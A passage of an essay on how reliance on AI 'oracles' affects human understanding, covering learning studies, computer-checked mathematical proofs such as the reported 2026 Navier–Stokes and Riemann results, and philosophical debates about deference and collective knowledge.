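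Lack and colleagues argue that text which proposes an idea, reconsiders it and reaches a conclusion looks like a person thinking, so readers come to treat the system as something that reasons. This alone wouldn't make anyone defer to it, since we know that other people think and still wouldn't ask most of them to calculate the dose of a medicine. But many people also believe that AI is cleverer and more objective than they are. Together, these beliefs may lead users to accept its conclusions without weighing the evidence themselves. Since the text may not describe how the system really reached its answer, Lack and colleagues conclude that it works more as persuasion than as explanation.

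They cite an experiment in which clinicians saw AI explanations that contradicted known medical facts, and some decided that the model must know something they didn't. In another, on diagnosing skin conditions, explanations made lay people more likely to go along with the AI, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice. This matches the studies of moral advice, in which people deferred about as much whether or not the advice came with good reasons.

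Lack and colleagues recommend actively discouraging people from asking models for reasons. This goes too far if the aim is to learn, because their evidence is mostly about people deciding whether to accept an answer. The programmers who asked for explanations and worked through them were among those who learned the most.

Their worry about authority would also change if the system were a real oracle, because it would then be superior rather than only seem so, and people would be right to accept its answers. People could still read through a long chain of reasons, agree with each step, and mistake this for understanding. An experiment could test that directly by giving two groups the same answers, showing only one group the reasoning, and asking both to predict their scores on an unaided test before taking it.

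### From one lesson to a lifetime of answers

None of these trials varied a single feature of an explanation while keeping the rest the same, so we can't conclude from them exactly what makes an explanation good. Learning was mostly associated with what people did besides reading the explanation. They tried the problem before seeing the answer, fixed their own mistakes, or asked about a solution after receiving it. The physics tutor's lesson had students try the problem first, and the programmers in the top row of the table asked about solutions without being prompted.

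Other features seem to affect only confidence. According to Lack and colleagues, a 2025 study by Ding and others found that people trusted an AI answer more when it came with citations, even if the citations were random. Readers can learn from a citation if they check it, but Lack and colleagues also cite research on Google's AI summaries in which fewer than 1% of users clicked through to a source.

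These trials were very different from a life spent with an oracle. The lessons took about an hour, and the researchers tested people on what they had just been doing. *The calculator analogy* points out that no long-term studies exist yet, because the technology is too new. Small losses could add up over the years, or people could learn to use these systems better, as a few of the programmers evidently had. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* cautions that current evidence doesn't prove that AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

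The participants had also grown up without an oracle. More than half of the people in the Trio experiment had been programming for at least seven years, so even those who learned nothing about Trio could program. Someone who had delegated to an oracle since her first lesson would have much less to connect a new explanation to. It is hard to say whether such people are already appearing. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of how people practise difficult skills, finds that newer learners practise in a different style from earlier ones. This style is consistent with practising with AI, but the study doesn't establish that AI caused the change.

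Trials also make people use a system in ways they might never choose. In one of Shen and Tamkin's early pilots, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in the next pilot, despite explicit warnings. The pupils with GPT Tutor couldn't ask it for the answer during the session, but at home they could have opened an ordinary chatbot, and a tutor that withholds answers is only useful to pupils who don't get them elsewhere.

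The two tutors that held back their answers both worked from solutions that people had written or checked, and teachers had a good idea of where students would go wrong. Such solutions and knowledge are easy to provide for school algebra and surface tension, but an oracle's users might not be able to provide them. Nobody could write a model solution for a result that no human has ever understood, or judge whether a hint about it was good, so the system would have to work out for itself which explanation people could follow.

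## Proofs that people cannot follow: mathematics from 1976 to 2026

In 1976, mathematicians first had to decide what to make of a proof that nobody could fully check by hand. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois had used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Part of the proof took the computer more than a thousand hours.

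The plan of the proof is easy to follow. Suppose some maps need five colours, and consider the one with the fewest countries. It can't contain a country with only three neighbours. If it did, we could merge that country into one of its neighbours. The new map would have one country fewer, so four colours would be enough for it. We could colour the new map and then bring the missing country back. Its three neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves a fourth for it. Mathematicians call an arrangement of countries *reducible* if an argument like this excludes it from the smallest map that needs five colours. Appel and Haken drew up a list of nearly 2,000 more complicated arrangements and showed that the smallest map would have to contain at least one of them. They then used a computer to show that each one was reducible. So there is no smallest map that needs five colours, and therefore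 no map that does.

Someone who follows this understands the strategy. But showing that one arrangement is reducible can mean checking many thousands of colourings, and no person has done that for the whole list.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that the 1976 computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem wasn't a proof in the traditional sense. He thought mathematicians accept a proof because they can survey it, and nobody had surveyed this one. In his view, they had good evidence that a long calculation had come out right, but it was the kind of evidence physicists get from experiments. He compared the case to a story about a Martian mathematician, Simon, the greatest on his planet. Simon proves many theorems in the usual way, then begins to announce results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to follow. His colleagues trust him, so they start to write "Simon says"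 as a justification. Tymoczko thought we have better reasons to trust computers than the Martians had to trust Simon, but that both cases rest on trust in a source.

An AI oracle resembles Simon more than the 1976 computer did, because Appel and Haken knew what they had programmed their machine to do.

In "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" (1994), the geometer William Thurston wrote that the controversy arose because people wanted to understand the proof as well as know the result. He thought it had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. He wanted mathematicians to ask how they advance human understanding, and he thought proving theorems was only part of the answer.

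Early in his career, Thurston proved a series of striking theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the field, and some were advising students to avoid it because he was solving its remaining problems. Thurston thought the field still had ideas left, and he blamed himself for writing papers that outsiders found hard to read and for giving people answers when they wanted understanding. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining his ideas and left results for others to prove, and that field grew.

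Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture shows that a proof can be thoroughly checked without being explained. The conjecture, from 1611, is that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Hales announced a proof in 1998 that combined some 300 pages with large computer calculations. Twelve referees spent about four years on it and reported that they were 99% certain it was right but couldn't check everything. Hales then organised a project, which ran from 2003 to 2014, to write out the whole proof in a form that a computer could check. This removed the remaining doubt but did not make the calculations easier to understand.

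### What a proof in Lean guarantees

The proofs of 2026 rely on Lean, a programming language in which a person or an AI system can write a theorem and its proof in full logical detail. A small piece of the software, the kernel, checks that every step follows from earlier steps and a few basic axioms. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

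Ruth's result about odd numbers takes only a few lines. The first line states that for every natural number n, the first n odd numbers add up to n². The rest proves the case n = 0 and then the step from n to n + 1, using n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)². If the kernel accepts the proof, Karl has to trust only the kernel and his own reading of the first line, not whoever wrote it.

That reading can go wrong. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. Suppose someone writes the odd numbers as 2i − 1 and adds them up from i = 0 to i = n. In ordinary arithmetic the first term is −1, so the total is n² − 1. In Lean's natural numbers the first term is 0, so the total is n². The kernel will therefore accept a proof that the sum is n², which is false in ordinary arithmetic.

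*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has listed to ask about a proof in Lean. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile, meaning that Lean accepts it? Does it prove the stated theorem? Does it exploit a bug in the kernel? Answering the first question takes someone who knows the subject, but this is manageable even when the proof runs to millions of lines, because the statement of a theorem is usually far shorter than its proof.

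None of these questions is about why the theorem is true. The kernel checks a brilliant idea and a routine calculation in the same way, and its output doesn't distinguish them. Someone could be nearly certain of a theorem on these grounds and, like Burnyeat's schoolboy, still not understand why it is true.

Until recently, mathematicians formalised few proofs. Cook (2026) recalls in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that writing formal proofs used to be "excruciatingly tedious". Hales's project took eleven years. In September 2026, an AI system formalised a proof of a famous problem in 17 hours.

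### From the Leiden Declaration to the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians had begun to organise before that happened. On 2 June, after a conference in Leiden the previous autumn, a working group of sixteen published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026), which set out what they wanted to protect. They say that proofs give both certainty and an understanding of why their conclusions are true, and they warn that automation could cause a permanent loss of broader understanding. Their suggestions include that mathematical organisations might require human descriptions of the central arguments in any result obtained by automated techniques. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration.

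The Navier–Stokes proof came on 8 September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. Nobody knew whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for the answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reported that an unreleased model had proved that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, a version of the problem that the prize rules allow. The successful group was about 10,000 copies of the model working together, and it produced the proof 88 hours after the first copies started. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, then wrote the Lean version. OpenAI did not claim the prize.

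Mathematicians soon agreed that the result was probably right, because the Lean code compiled, but the 166-page paper taught them very little. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford says it has been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, complains that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. He thinks it could advance the field after serious rewriting. (There was also a quarrel over credit, because two mathematicians working on related equations suspected that OpenAI had drawn on their work, which the company denies.)

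Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, perhaps the most prestigious prize in mathematics, published a declaration that the goals of AI companies and mathematicians were severely misaligned. They included Maynard and Terence Tao, who posted the text on his blog.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts in 372 groups, having given the model about 4,000 problems (The Indian Express, *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because one proof contained a sign error, and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version at that point (Techno-Science, *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, 2026), but the three withdrawn manuscripts did not (thezvi, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026). Tao shared a statement from the Association for Human Mathematics that called the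 release a demonstration of power rather than of learning (Mediafax, *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*).

### The paper and the code

The same day, the mathematicians Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean check did not establish that the Navier–Stokes paper's proof was correct. They explain the problem with a school-level example. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They asked a chatbot to translate a bad proof of this into Lean. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression is 1 and the product is −1. The chatbot returned code that compiled, but the code used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and so proved the true theorem by a different argument. Someone who saw only that the code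 compiled might conclude that the bad proof was correct.

They found similar differences in OpenAI's work. One step of the paper bounds the size of one function using the derivatives of another (its rates of change, their rates of change, and so on). The paper claims that four extra derivatives are enough, while the Lean code uses five. Elsewhere, the paper and the code bound the effect of the fluid's pressure with different formulas and different arguments.

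Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the paper is wrong, and the first difference is probably harmless. The Lean proof reaches the theorem with five derivatives, so nobody needs the paper's stronger claim to believe the result. OpenAI has said its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

The finding matters a good deal for understanding, though. The guarantee covers only the code, which hardly anyone will read. A mathematician who spends a month trying to learn from an argument in the paper can't assume that a computer has checked it.

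Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no general method can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. In a technical sense, this task is even harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, which is also impossible in general. The proof applies only to methods that must work for every text, so it doesn't rule out comparing one paper with one piece of code, as they did.

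### Claims since late October

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. One was a proof, in any number of dimensions, of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a thin needle needs to point in every direction. Another was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems. The company released its model's output on both. It held back the third, a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Proving this is the first half of another of Clay's million-dollar problems.

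A committee of five physicists assessed the Yang–Mills proof and said on 10 November that it was satisfied. The committee had checked that the Lean code stated the right problem, and it published the code, which is about a million lines long. The written proof was still unpublished, and Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes the committee as saying "we do not claim to fully understand" it.

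On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis describes how far the number of primes below a given point can differ from a simple estimate, and many mathematicians consider it the most important open problem in their subject. Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean code and no paper. The next day, the organisation that develops Lean and the one that supports its main library of mathematics certified the statement and the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

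Alpöge said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later called this a joke and put the figure at 60,000. Alpöge also suspects that most of those pages are unnecessary.

At the end of November 2026, the main results stood as follows.

| Result | Status | What people can read |
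|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | Lean proof compiles; Clay says the problem has "apparently been settled" but is reviewing it | OpenAI's paper, which differs from the Lean proof in places, and a later account by two mathematicians |
| The 372 groups of October | About 42% of main results in Lean soon after release; the others depend on human checking | 719 manuscripts, after three withdrawals |
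| Kakeya conjecture and Exponential Time Hypothesis | Claimed by OpenAI | The model's output |
| Yang–Mills theory, first half of the problem | Lean proof published; committee satisfied | The Lean code only |
| Riemann hypothesis | Lean statement and proof certified | The Lean code only |
| Navier–Stokes without an outside force | Claimed by Buckmaster and Alpöge; no outside check yet | A 79-page paper, without a data file that one key step needs |

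The Yang–Mills and Riemann results are the clearest cases so far of theorems that are verified but not understood.

### Whether solving problems is a proxy for understanding

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) reproduces the declaration in which the Fields medallists argue that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight, because nobody could do it without new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified those ideas until they were fit for a textbook. The medallists call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. If companies measure progress by the number of solved problems, they may get solutions without understanding. The medallists add that AI-conceived ideas won't become "fully alive" unless mathematicians take care of them, and they fear that mass-producing true and false statements could destroy fertile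 ground.

Thurston's experience with foliations supports this last worry, since one person's rapid success was enough to empty the field. It is only one case, and he thought better explanations would have helped. Another drawback, according to Tao (quoted in Willison, 2026), is that even a rumour about somebody's research can now set off a huge AI effort to solve the problem first, so mathematicians have a reason to stop sharing promising ideas.

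The argument about proxies is strongest for the Riemann hypothesis. Most mathematicians had believed it for decades, and many published results begin by assuming it. The proof makes those results secure but has changed hardly anyone's mind. Mathematicians wanted a proof mainly for what it would teach them. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports a March interview in which Tao said people prize such problems because they are fairly sure that a solution requires a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. He may still be right, since the 17 million lines might contain new mathematics that no one has found yet. One number theorist has said that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

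Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, agreed with much of the declaration but didn't sign it. *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026) describes a spectrum of mathematicians between those who mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means, and those who mainly want to understand and value problems as a means. He thinks it has been good to have both, and he doesn't want to tell a large fraction of his colleagues, or himself, that they have the wrong temperament.

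This is a fair objection to the claim that everyone does mathematics for the sake of understanding. But if problem-solvers seek understanding in order to find solutions, and a machine can find the solutions without their help, they lose their reason for trying to understand, and often the problem they were working on.

Gowers also gives a good example of what people learn from problems they don't solve. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says among other things that two cubes never add up to a third. An oracle could have told him in a second that Euler had dealt with cubes two centuries earlier. Gowers began by working out the gaps between successive cubes (7, 19, 37, 61 and so on, the numbers in Ruth's list) and tried to see why none of them was a cube. He couldn't, but he noticed that the gaps between the gaps (12, 18, 24) go up by a constant 6, and he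 went on to find a similar rule for fourth powers, fifth powers and so on. His proof attempt failed, but when a teacher later covered these patterns, he understood them far better than he would have otherwise.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, is more relaxed about opaque proofs. In the first of Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding has always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, a kind of complete catalogue of the building blocks of symmetry, takes up thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. Mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they haven't digested, so their understanding is selective. Nguyen calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury", since nature is full of things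 we don't understand. If AI finds useful truths that are beyond us, he thinks we should be glad to have them, as we are glad of satellite navigation and don't miss the old struggle to determine longitude.

Nguyen is right about individuals. A number theorist who uses a theorem from geometry may not understand its proof. But she could normally ask a colleague who does understand it, whereas nobody can yet explain the Riemann proof to anyone. The classification of finite simple groups lies between the two, because different people understand different parts of it. The comparison with longitude fails for a similar reason. Sailors wanted to know where they were, and a device that told them gave them everything they wanted. If mathematicians want to know why the primes behave as they do, a certificate doesn't give them that. (It might well satisfy an engineer who needs the result.)

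The second reply is by M. Levent Doğan, a researcher at LMU in Munich. He agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but he has two objections to using this as the main criticism of AI. The first is that universities and journals have rewarded people for producing papers for decades, so it would be strange for mathematicians to blame machines for being good at it. He thinks the medallists missed a chance to call for a change in these rewards. His second objection, which he considers deeper, is that the criticism assumes AI will become extremely good at proving theorems while remaining fundamentally limited elsewhere.

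The first objection is more awkward for the medallists than damaging to their argument. They can admit that counting papers was always a poor measure, but add that it did less harm when writing a good paper usually took some understanding. The second objection is stronger. If AI systems could explain proofs as well as they find them, the medallists' contrast between results and understanding would be an argument for better explanations, not against AI mathematics.

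In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede say that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, so they would prefer not to call the Riemann result a proof. Their view is close to Tymoczko's. They are entitled to use the word that way, but whatever the result is called, people have excellent reason to believe the Riemann hypothesis and would like to know why it is true.

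### Rewriting the proofs

The Navier–Stokes proof already has a more readable account, by Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University in Shanghai. They published the first half, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026), within weeks of OpenAI's announcement, and the second half, *Part II* (2026), in November. They claim no original mathematical contribution and say they want to make the argument accessible.

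On their account, the proof has two main stages. The first constructs a vortex that collapses towards a point while its speed grows without limit. This vortex nearly obeys the equations, but the momentum doesn't balance in a ring-shaped region around its axis. An outside force could correct this imbalance, but it would also have to become infinite, and the problem allows only smooth forces.

The second stage adds rapid ripples to the flow in that region. A ripple moves the fluid back and forth equally, so its average velocity is zero. But the equations also contain the velocity multiplied by itself. If a quantity swings equally between −1 and 1, its average is zero, but its square has a positive average because it is never negative. Ripples can therefore carry momentum in one direction without carrying any fluid on average, and ripples of the right size and direction supply what was missing.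 They leave smaller errors, which repeated corrections reduce until the remaining force is smooth.

This is the sort of explanation that Gómez-Serrano missed, because it separates the main idea from the routine estimates, though it doesn't cover the whole proof. Lei and Ren also changed the argument. They introduce a simpler model to explain how the core of the vortex works, and they reconstruct the fluid's pressure once per round of corrections, where OpenAI's paper does so several times. People who can alter a proof and say why it still works understand far more than Karl did by memorising a caption. Because of these changes, OpenAI's Lean code doesn't guarantee their version, so readers will have to check it in the traditional way.

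The two parts come to more than 280 pages, so the readable account is longer than the original. The written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, at 60,000 pages, is about 360 times as long as OpenAI's paper. If each of the 719 manuscripts needed two specialists for two months, the total would be about 240 years of work. Most of them are probably easier than Navier–Stokes, and many may not be worth the effort, but more will arrive in the meantime. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI has said it will pay for workshops and conferences to help people understand major AI-made results, which would help with a few famous theorems.

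For the rest, machines would have to do much of the rewriting. The early signs are poor but not hopeless. Scientific American reports that when Buckmaster and Alpöge used AI models to prove a related result in August, the models' English explanation was barely readable, and the two began working through the steps one at a time. But developers have mostly rewarded models for being right, and training for readable solutions has worked on school problems. OpenAI also says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that a disproof its model found in May has already inspired further mathematics, which would mean that people can already use some of what these systems produce.

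A machine could also rewrite a proof clearly but incorrectly, or write a clear proof that isn't the one Lean checked. Readers who can follow the steps may catch such mistakes, and machines can help them. When Bastounis and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra which step of the Navier–Stokes paper worried them, it found the mismatch between four derivatives and five in under four minutes.

Some theorems may have no explanation short enough for people. In 1997 a team cut the four-colour theorem's list of arrangements to 633, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof, but after fifty years of attention nobody has found a proof that a person could check without a computer. Everyone can still follow the strategy, which is to take the smallest map that would need five colours and remove a country. An opaque oracle's proofs might often be similar, with a plan that people understand and thousands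 of cases that they take on trust. That is much better than being given 17 million lines of code, and for many theorems it may be enough.

The Yang–Mills proof is a hopeful case because people already know some of the ideas. It builds on work that Tadeusz Balaban, a mathematician at Rutgers University, did in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that ten Balabans would have finished the work by the 1990s. On that view, the machine supplied labour more than insight. Mathematicians who know Balaban's papers should therefore be able to understand the proof once they can read it. Nobody can say the same of the Riemann proof yet. If someone publishes a readable version, an unaided transfer test would show whether its readers have understood the idea.

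## What a community loses when most of its members defer

Even if a few dozen number theorists come to understand the Riemann proof, everyone else will still take their word for it. Such deference isn't new. In "Epistemic Dependence" (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig pointed out that people defer to experts on most of what they believe, and that experts constantly defer to each other. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done or checked all the work alone. Hardwig thought that people who insisted on working everything out for themselves would be less rational for it. He concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the knower in such cases is the whole group.

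If he is right, a community isn't worse off just because most of its members defer on most questions, since this is true of every modern community. So if AI oracles would harm a community, the harm must have another source. One possibility is that nobody who understands the answer would be left to defer to.

### Relying on an expert and relying on an oracle

Suppose Karl's pharmacist warns him not to take two medicines together. She may not know why, but she can ask a pharmacologist, who knows that one drug blocks the enzyme that breaks down the other. If an oracle had issued the same warning and nobody could explain it, Karl would be just as safe. But suppose he then asks something the warning doesn't cover, such as whether half a dose would be all right. A pharmacologist who knows about the enzyme can work that out, while people who have only the warning must go back to the oracle.

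Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, make a similar point about Hardwig. They think it is fine to depend on a human expert because a member of the community still has the understanding, and others can question that person and hold them to account. When nobody understands an AI system's output, the community has no such member. They mention the opposing view of the philosopher Ortmann, who thinks that relying on AI requires only that it has proved reliable. They answer that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but science also aims at understanding.

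Hardwig's case of 99 physicists shows that no one person needs to have all the understanding. In *collective understanding*, different members grasp different parts and depend on each other for the rest. As Heidari and Mohseni note, Kenneth Boyd has pointed out that if no member has to grasp anything, the group's understanding is empty, and a library could have it. Some members must understand the parts, and presumably somebody must also see how the parts fit together. If ten people each understood a tenth of a proof and none knew the overall plan, it would be odd to say that the ten understood why the theorem is true.

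In a one-page story in *Nature*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2000) imagined a community that can no longer reach this kind of understanding. The narrator edits a scientific journal that last received a report of original research 25 years ago. "Metahumans", whose parents chose gene therapy for them before birth, now do all the frontier science and share it through a "digital neural transfer" that ordinary brains can't receive. Human scientists now interpret metahuman work. Some decipher cryptic translations of metahuman papers, some take metahuman devices apart to find out how they work, and some study metahuman laboratories from a distance with instruments they don't understand either.

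The editor mentions critics who compare this work to Native Americans researching how to smelt bronze when they could get European steel tools. He defends the work because it adds to human knowledge and because humans may notice uses that metahumans would never think of, such as a treatment that gradually upgrades an adult's mind.

These scientists still work hard to earn their understanding. Experiments have confirmed one scholar's interpretation of some genetics papers, much as Lei and Ren made sense of the Navier–Stokes proof. But the genetics papers were ten years old, and the scientists can study only what metahumans have chosen to work on. They can no longer produce such results themselves, and they have lost most of their say over which questions science pursues.

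### A test for what to delegate

Heidari and Mohseni want to prevent both losses. They assume for the sake of argument that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers, so their case doesn't depend on the errors AI makes today. They think one indispensable aim of science is *durable collective human understanding*, which they define as a community's "shared grasp of how and why the world works". People show this grasp when they can explain, predict and contest claims. The understanding must be spread across the community's human members, who must pass the ability on to new members.

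The last condition means that an archive isn't enough. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) uses surgery as an example. We could record every operation ever performed, but nobody would attempt open-heart surgery after only watching the recordings.

Heidari and Mohseni give three rationales for caring about this sort of understanding:

- **Intrinsic.** Understanding is valuable in itself, over and above the knowledge that comes with it.
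- **Instrumental.** A community that understands its tools and treatments can anticipate failures, find their causes and correct them.
- **Collective self-determination.** People govern their world only if they decide together what to pursue, and they can't contest what they don't understand.

They derive a two-part test from this. First, researchers may hand a task to AI only if scientists as a group can still understand, defend and challenge the results without its help, and won't lose the skills to do so. Second, accountable humans must continue to judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for people.

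The test allows researchers to have AI search the literature for a systematic review, because the understanding lies mostly in putting the studies together. They can also have it check proofs they wrote themselves. But an ethnographer can't have a chatbot do her fieldwork, because her relationship with the people she studies is the method. Since nobody can see whether a researcher thought first and asked the AI afterwards, Heidari and Mohseni would mostly check whether people can defend their work without help, in oral exams and replies to reviewers. Heidari discloses that the wording of both the definition and the test in their own paper came from suggestions by the AI model Claude, adopted with minor changes. By their standard, this is acceptable if they can both defend the definition and the test without help.

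They reply to five objections.

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge could delay a cure and cost lives. | Doctors can use a treatment that works before anyone understands it, as they did with general anaesthesia. In an exceptional emergency, a community can decide democratically to postpone understanding. |
| Scientists have always relied on other people's understanding. | In those cases, some member of the community had the understanding. |
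| AI systems could count as members of the community. | What they understand is still not human understanding unless people can acquire it. |
| An AI that knew our values perfectly could choose the research questions. | Someone who could predict an election with certainty still couldn't replace it, because the result gets its authority from the voting. |
| Science loses understanding all the time, for example when software replaces hand calculation. | Specialists and toolmakers usually kept what others lost. AI can take over a whole task, including the checking, so that nobody keeps it. |

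The reply about AI members mostly restates the definition and won't persuade someone who doesn't already care whether the understanding is human. The reply about a delayed cure is better, but as Heidari and Mohseni admit, money spent on explaining a treatment that already works still can't be spent on finding another.

They also propose two labels for findings. A finding is *verified* when somebody has checked it by methods the community accepts, and *understood* when members of the community can also explain, defend and contest it. Researchers would state in their papers which label applies to any result that AI found, and whether their own arguments rely on results that nobody understands. Funders would pay people to turn verified findings into understood ones, starting with those that would do the most damage if they were wrong. Most of this would cost little, and it would stop opaque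 results from spreading through the literature unnoticed. Deciding when a result is understood would be harder, because understanding comes in degrees. One specialist's claim to have followed a proof wouldn't show that the community can contest it.

### If the oracle is reliable and aligned

An oracle is *aligned* if it pursues human ends and not others of its own. Heidari and Mohseni say that if people could verify that the oracle was both reliable and aligned, the instrumental rationale would matter less and the other two would matter as much as before.

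The first part of their test, which requires human understanding, rests on the intrinsic and instrumental rationales. The second part, which requires human direction, rests on self-determination. If the oracle is trustworthy, the instrumental rationale is weaker, so the requirement that people understand the results would rest mostly on the claim that understanding is good in itself, which philosophers have disputed since Kvanvig.

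Self-determination might further support the case for earned understanding, but not for every kind. A town can decide democratically whether to add fluoride to its water without anyone at the meeting knowing how fluoride hardens teeth. The voters need to know what is likely to happen under each option and whether they want it. An aligned oracle could tell them what is likely to happen, but they would have to work out for themselves whether they want it. So self-determination seems to depend much more on people understanding what is at stake in a choice than on their understanding the mechanism.

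The instrumental rationale is harder to dismiss than it looks. Somebody has to verify that the oracle is reliable and aligned, and Heidari and Mohseni point out that this check can't rely wholly on the systems being checked. A system that was right about chemistry last year may be wrong about something new. Even a perfect oracle could become unavailable because of a war or a dispute with the company that owns it. A community that had kept its understanding could carry on, at least slowly.

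### What other people gain when someone thinks for herself

A belief is *non-deferential* when a person holds it for her own reasons and not just because someone else told her. People often prefer to hold such beliefs. In "The Social Value of Non-Deferential Belief" (2016), Hazlett argued that this preference needn't be selfish, because non-deferential beliefs can benefit other people too.

We can see one such benefit by counting errors. The intensive-care doctor's own judgement was right 80% of the time, compared with 99% for the oracle. Over 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the oracle would make 10 mistakes. If the doctor's errors were independent of the oracle's, she would disagree with it on 8 of those mistakes and on 198 questions that it got right. She would be right in only 8 of 206 disagreements, or about 4%, so when she disagrees with the oracle, she should go with its answer.

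Suppose thirteen such people answer separately. If their errors are also independent of each other, the majority is right 99.3% of the time. It disagrees with the oracle on about 17 of every 1,000 questions and is right on about 10 of those. These disagreements form a short list of questions to investigate, which includes nearly all of the oracle's mistakes. But if seven of the thirteen defer, the majority always agrees with the oracle and the list is empty.

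People's errors are never fully independent, and on the hardest questions people may do no better than guess, so real groups would catch far fewer mistakes than the group in the example. The benefit in the example comes from independent judgement and doesn't require anyone to disbelieve the oracle. Each person could write down her own answer before looking at the oracle's, and then accept the oracle's.

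A community's beliefs may also become less accurate when everyone consults the same system. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, finds in a theoretical model that replacing several specialised AI systems with one global system makes people's long-run beliefs less accurate on at least one matter.

These numbers also help with a dispute over what individuals should do with an authority's answer. According to *preemptionism*, which Zagzebski has defended for human authorities, the answer should replace your own reasons. Its main support is a track-record argument: if the authority is right more often than you are, mixing in your own reasons can only make you less accurate.

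In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) argues that people should weigh an AI's answer together with their other evidence, rather than let it replace their own reasoning. Users tend to assume that a system with an impressive record has already considered everything they know, but it may not have. And if a doctor drops her own reasoning in favour of an answer that comes without reasons, she has no other reasoning to replace it.

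People who correctly weigh their own judgement against the oracle's don't become less accurate. Suppose the oracle's record gives odds of 99 to 1 in favour of its answer, and one person's independent judgement gives odds of 4 to 1 against it. Together they give about 25 to 1 in favour, so she should still accept the answer, but with 96% confidence instead of 99%. If four such people independently disagree, their combined odds against the answer are 256 to 1, which outweigh the oracle's 99 to 1. The track-record argument therefore works only against people who give their own reasons too much weight. But those reasons must be independent of the oracle's. If the oracle has already taken Karl's evidence into account, he would be counting that evidence twice.

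Lange's practical rule is closer to preemptionism than this suggests. A user defers to the system unless the question lies outside its tested domain, there are signs of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or she has evidence the system probably didn't consider. Lange hopes that staying alert for these exceptions will keep experts from losing their skills. That seems optimistic if the exceptions are rare, since a radiologist who accepts 99 readings out of 100 gets little practice at making her own.

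### Models of knowledge collapse

So far, the community has been held fixed while its members decide whether to defer. Two formal models describe what happens when each generation inherits what the last one left.

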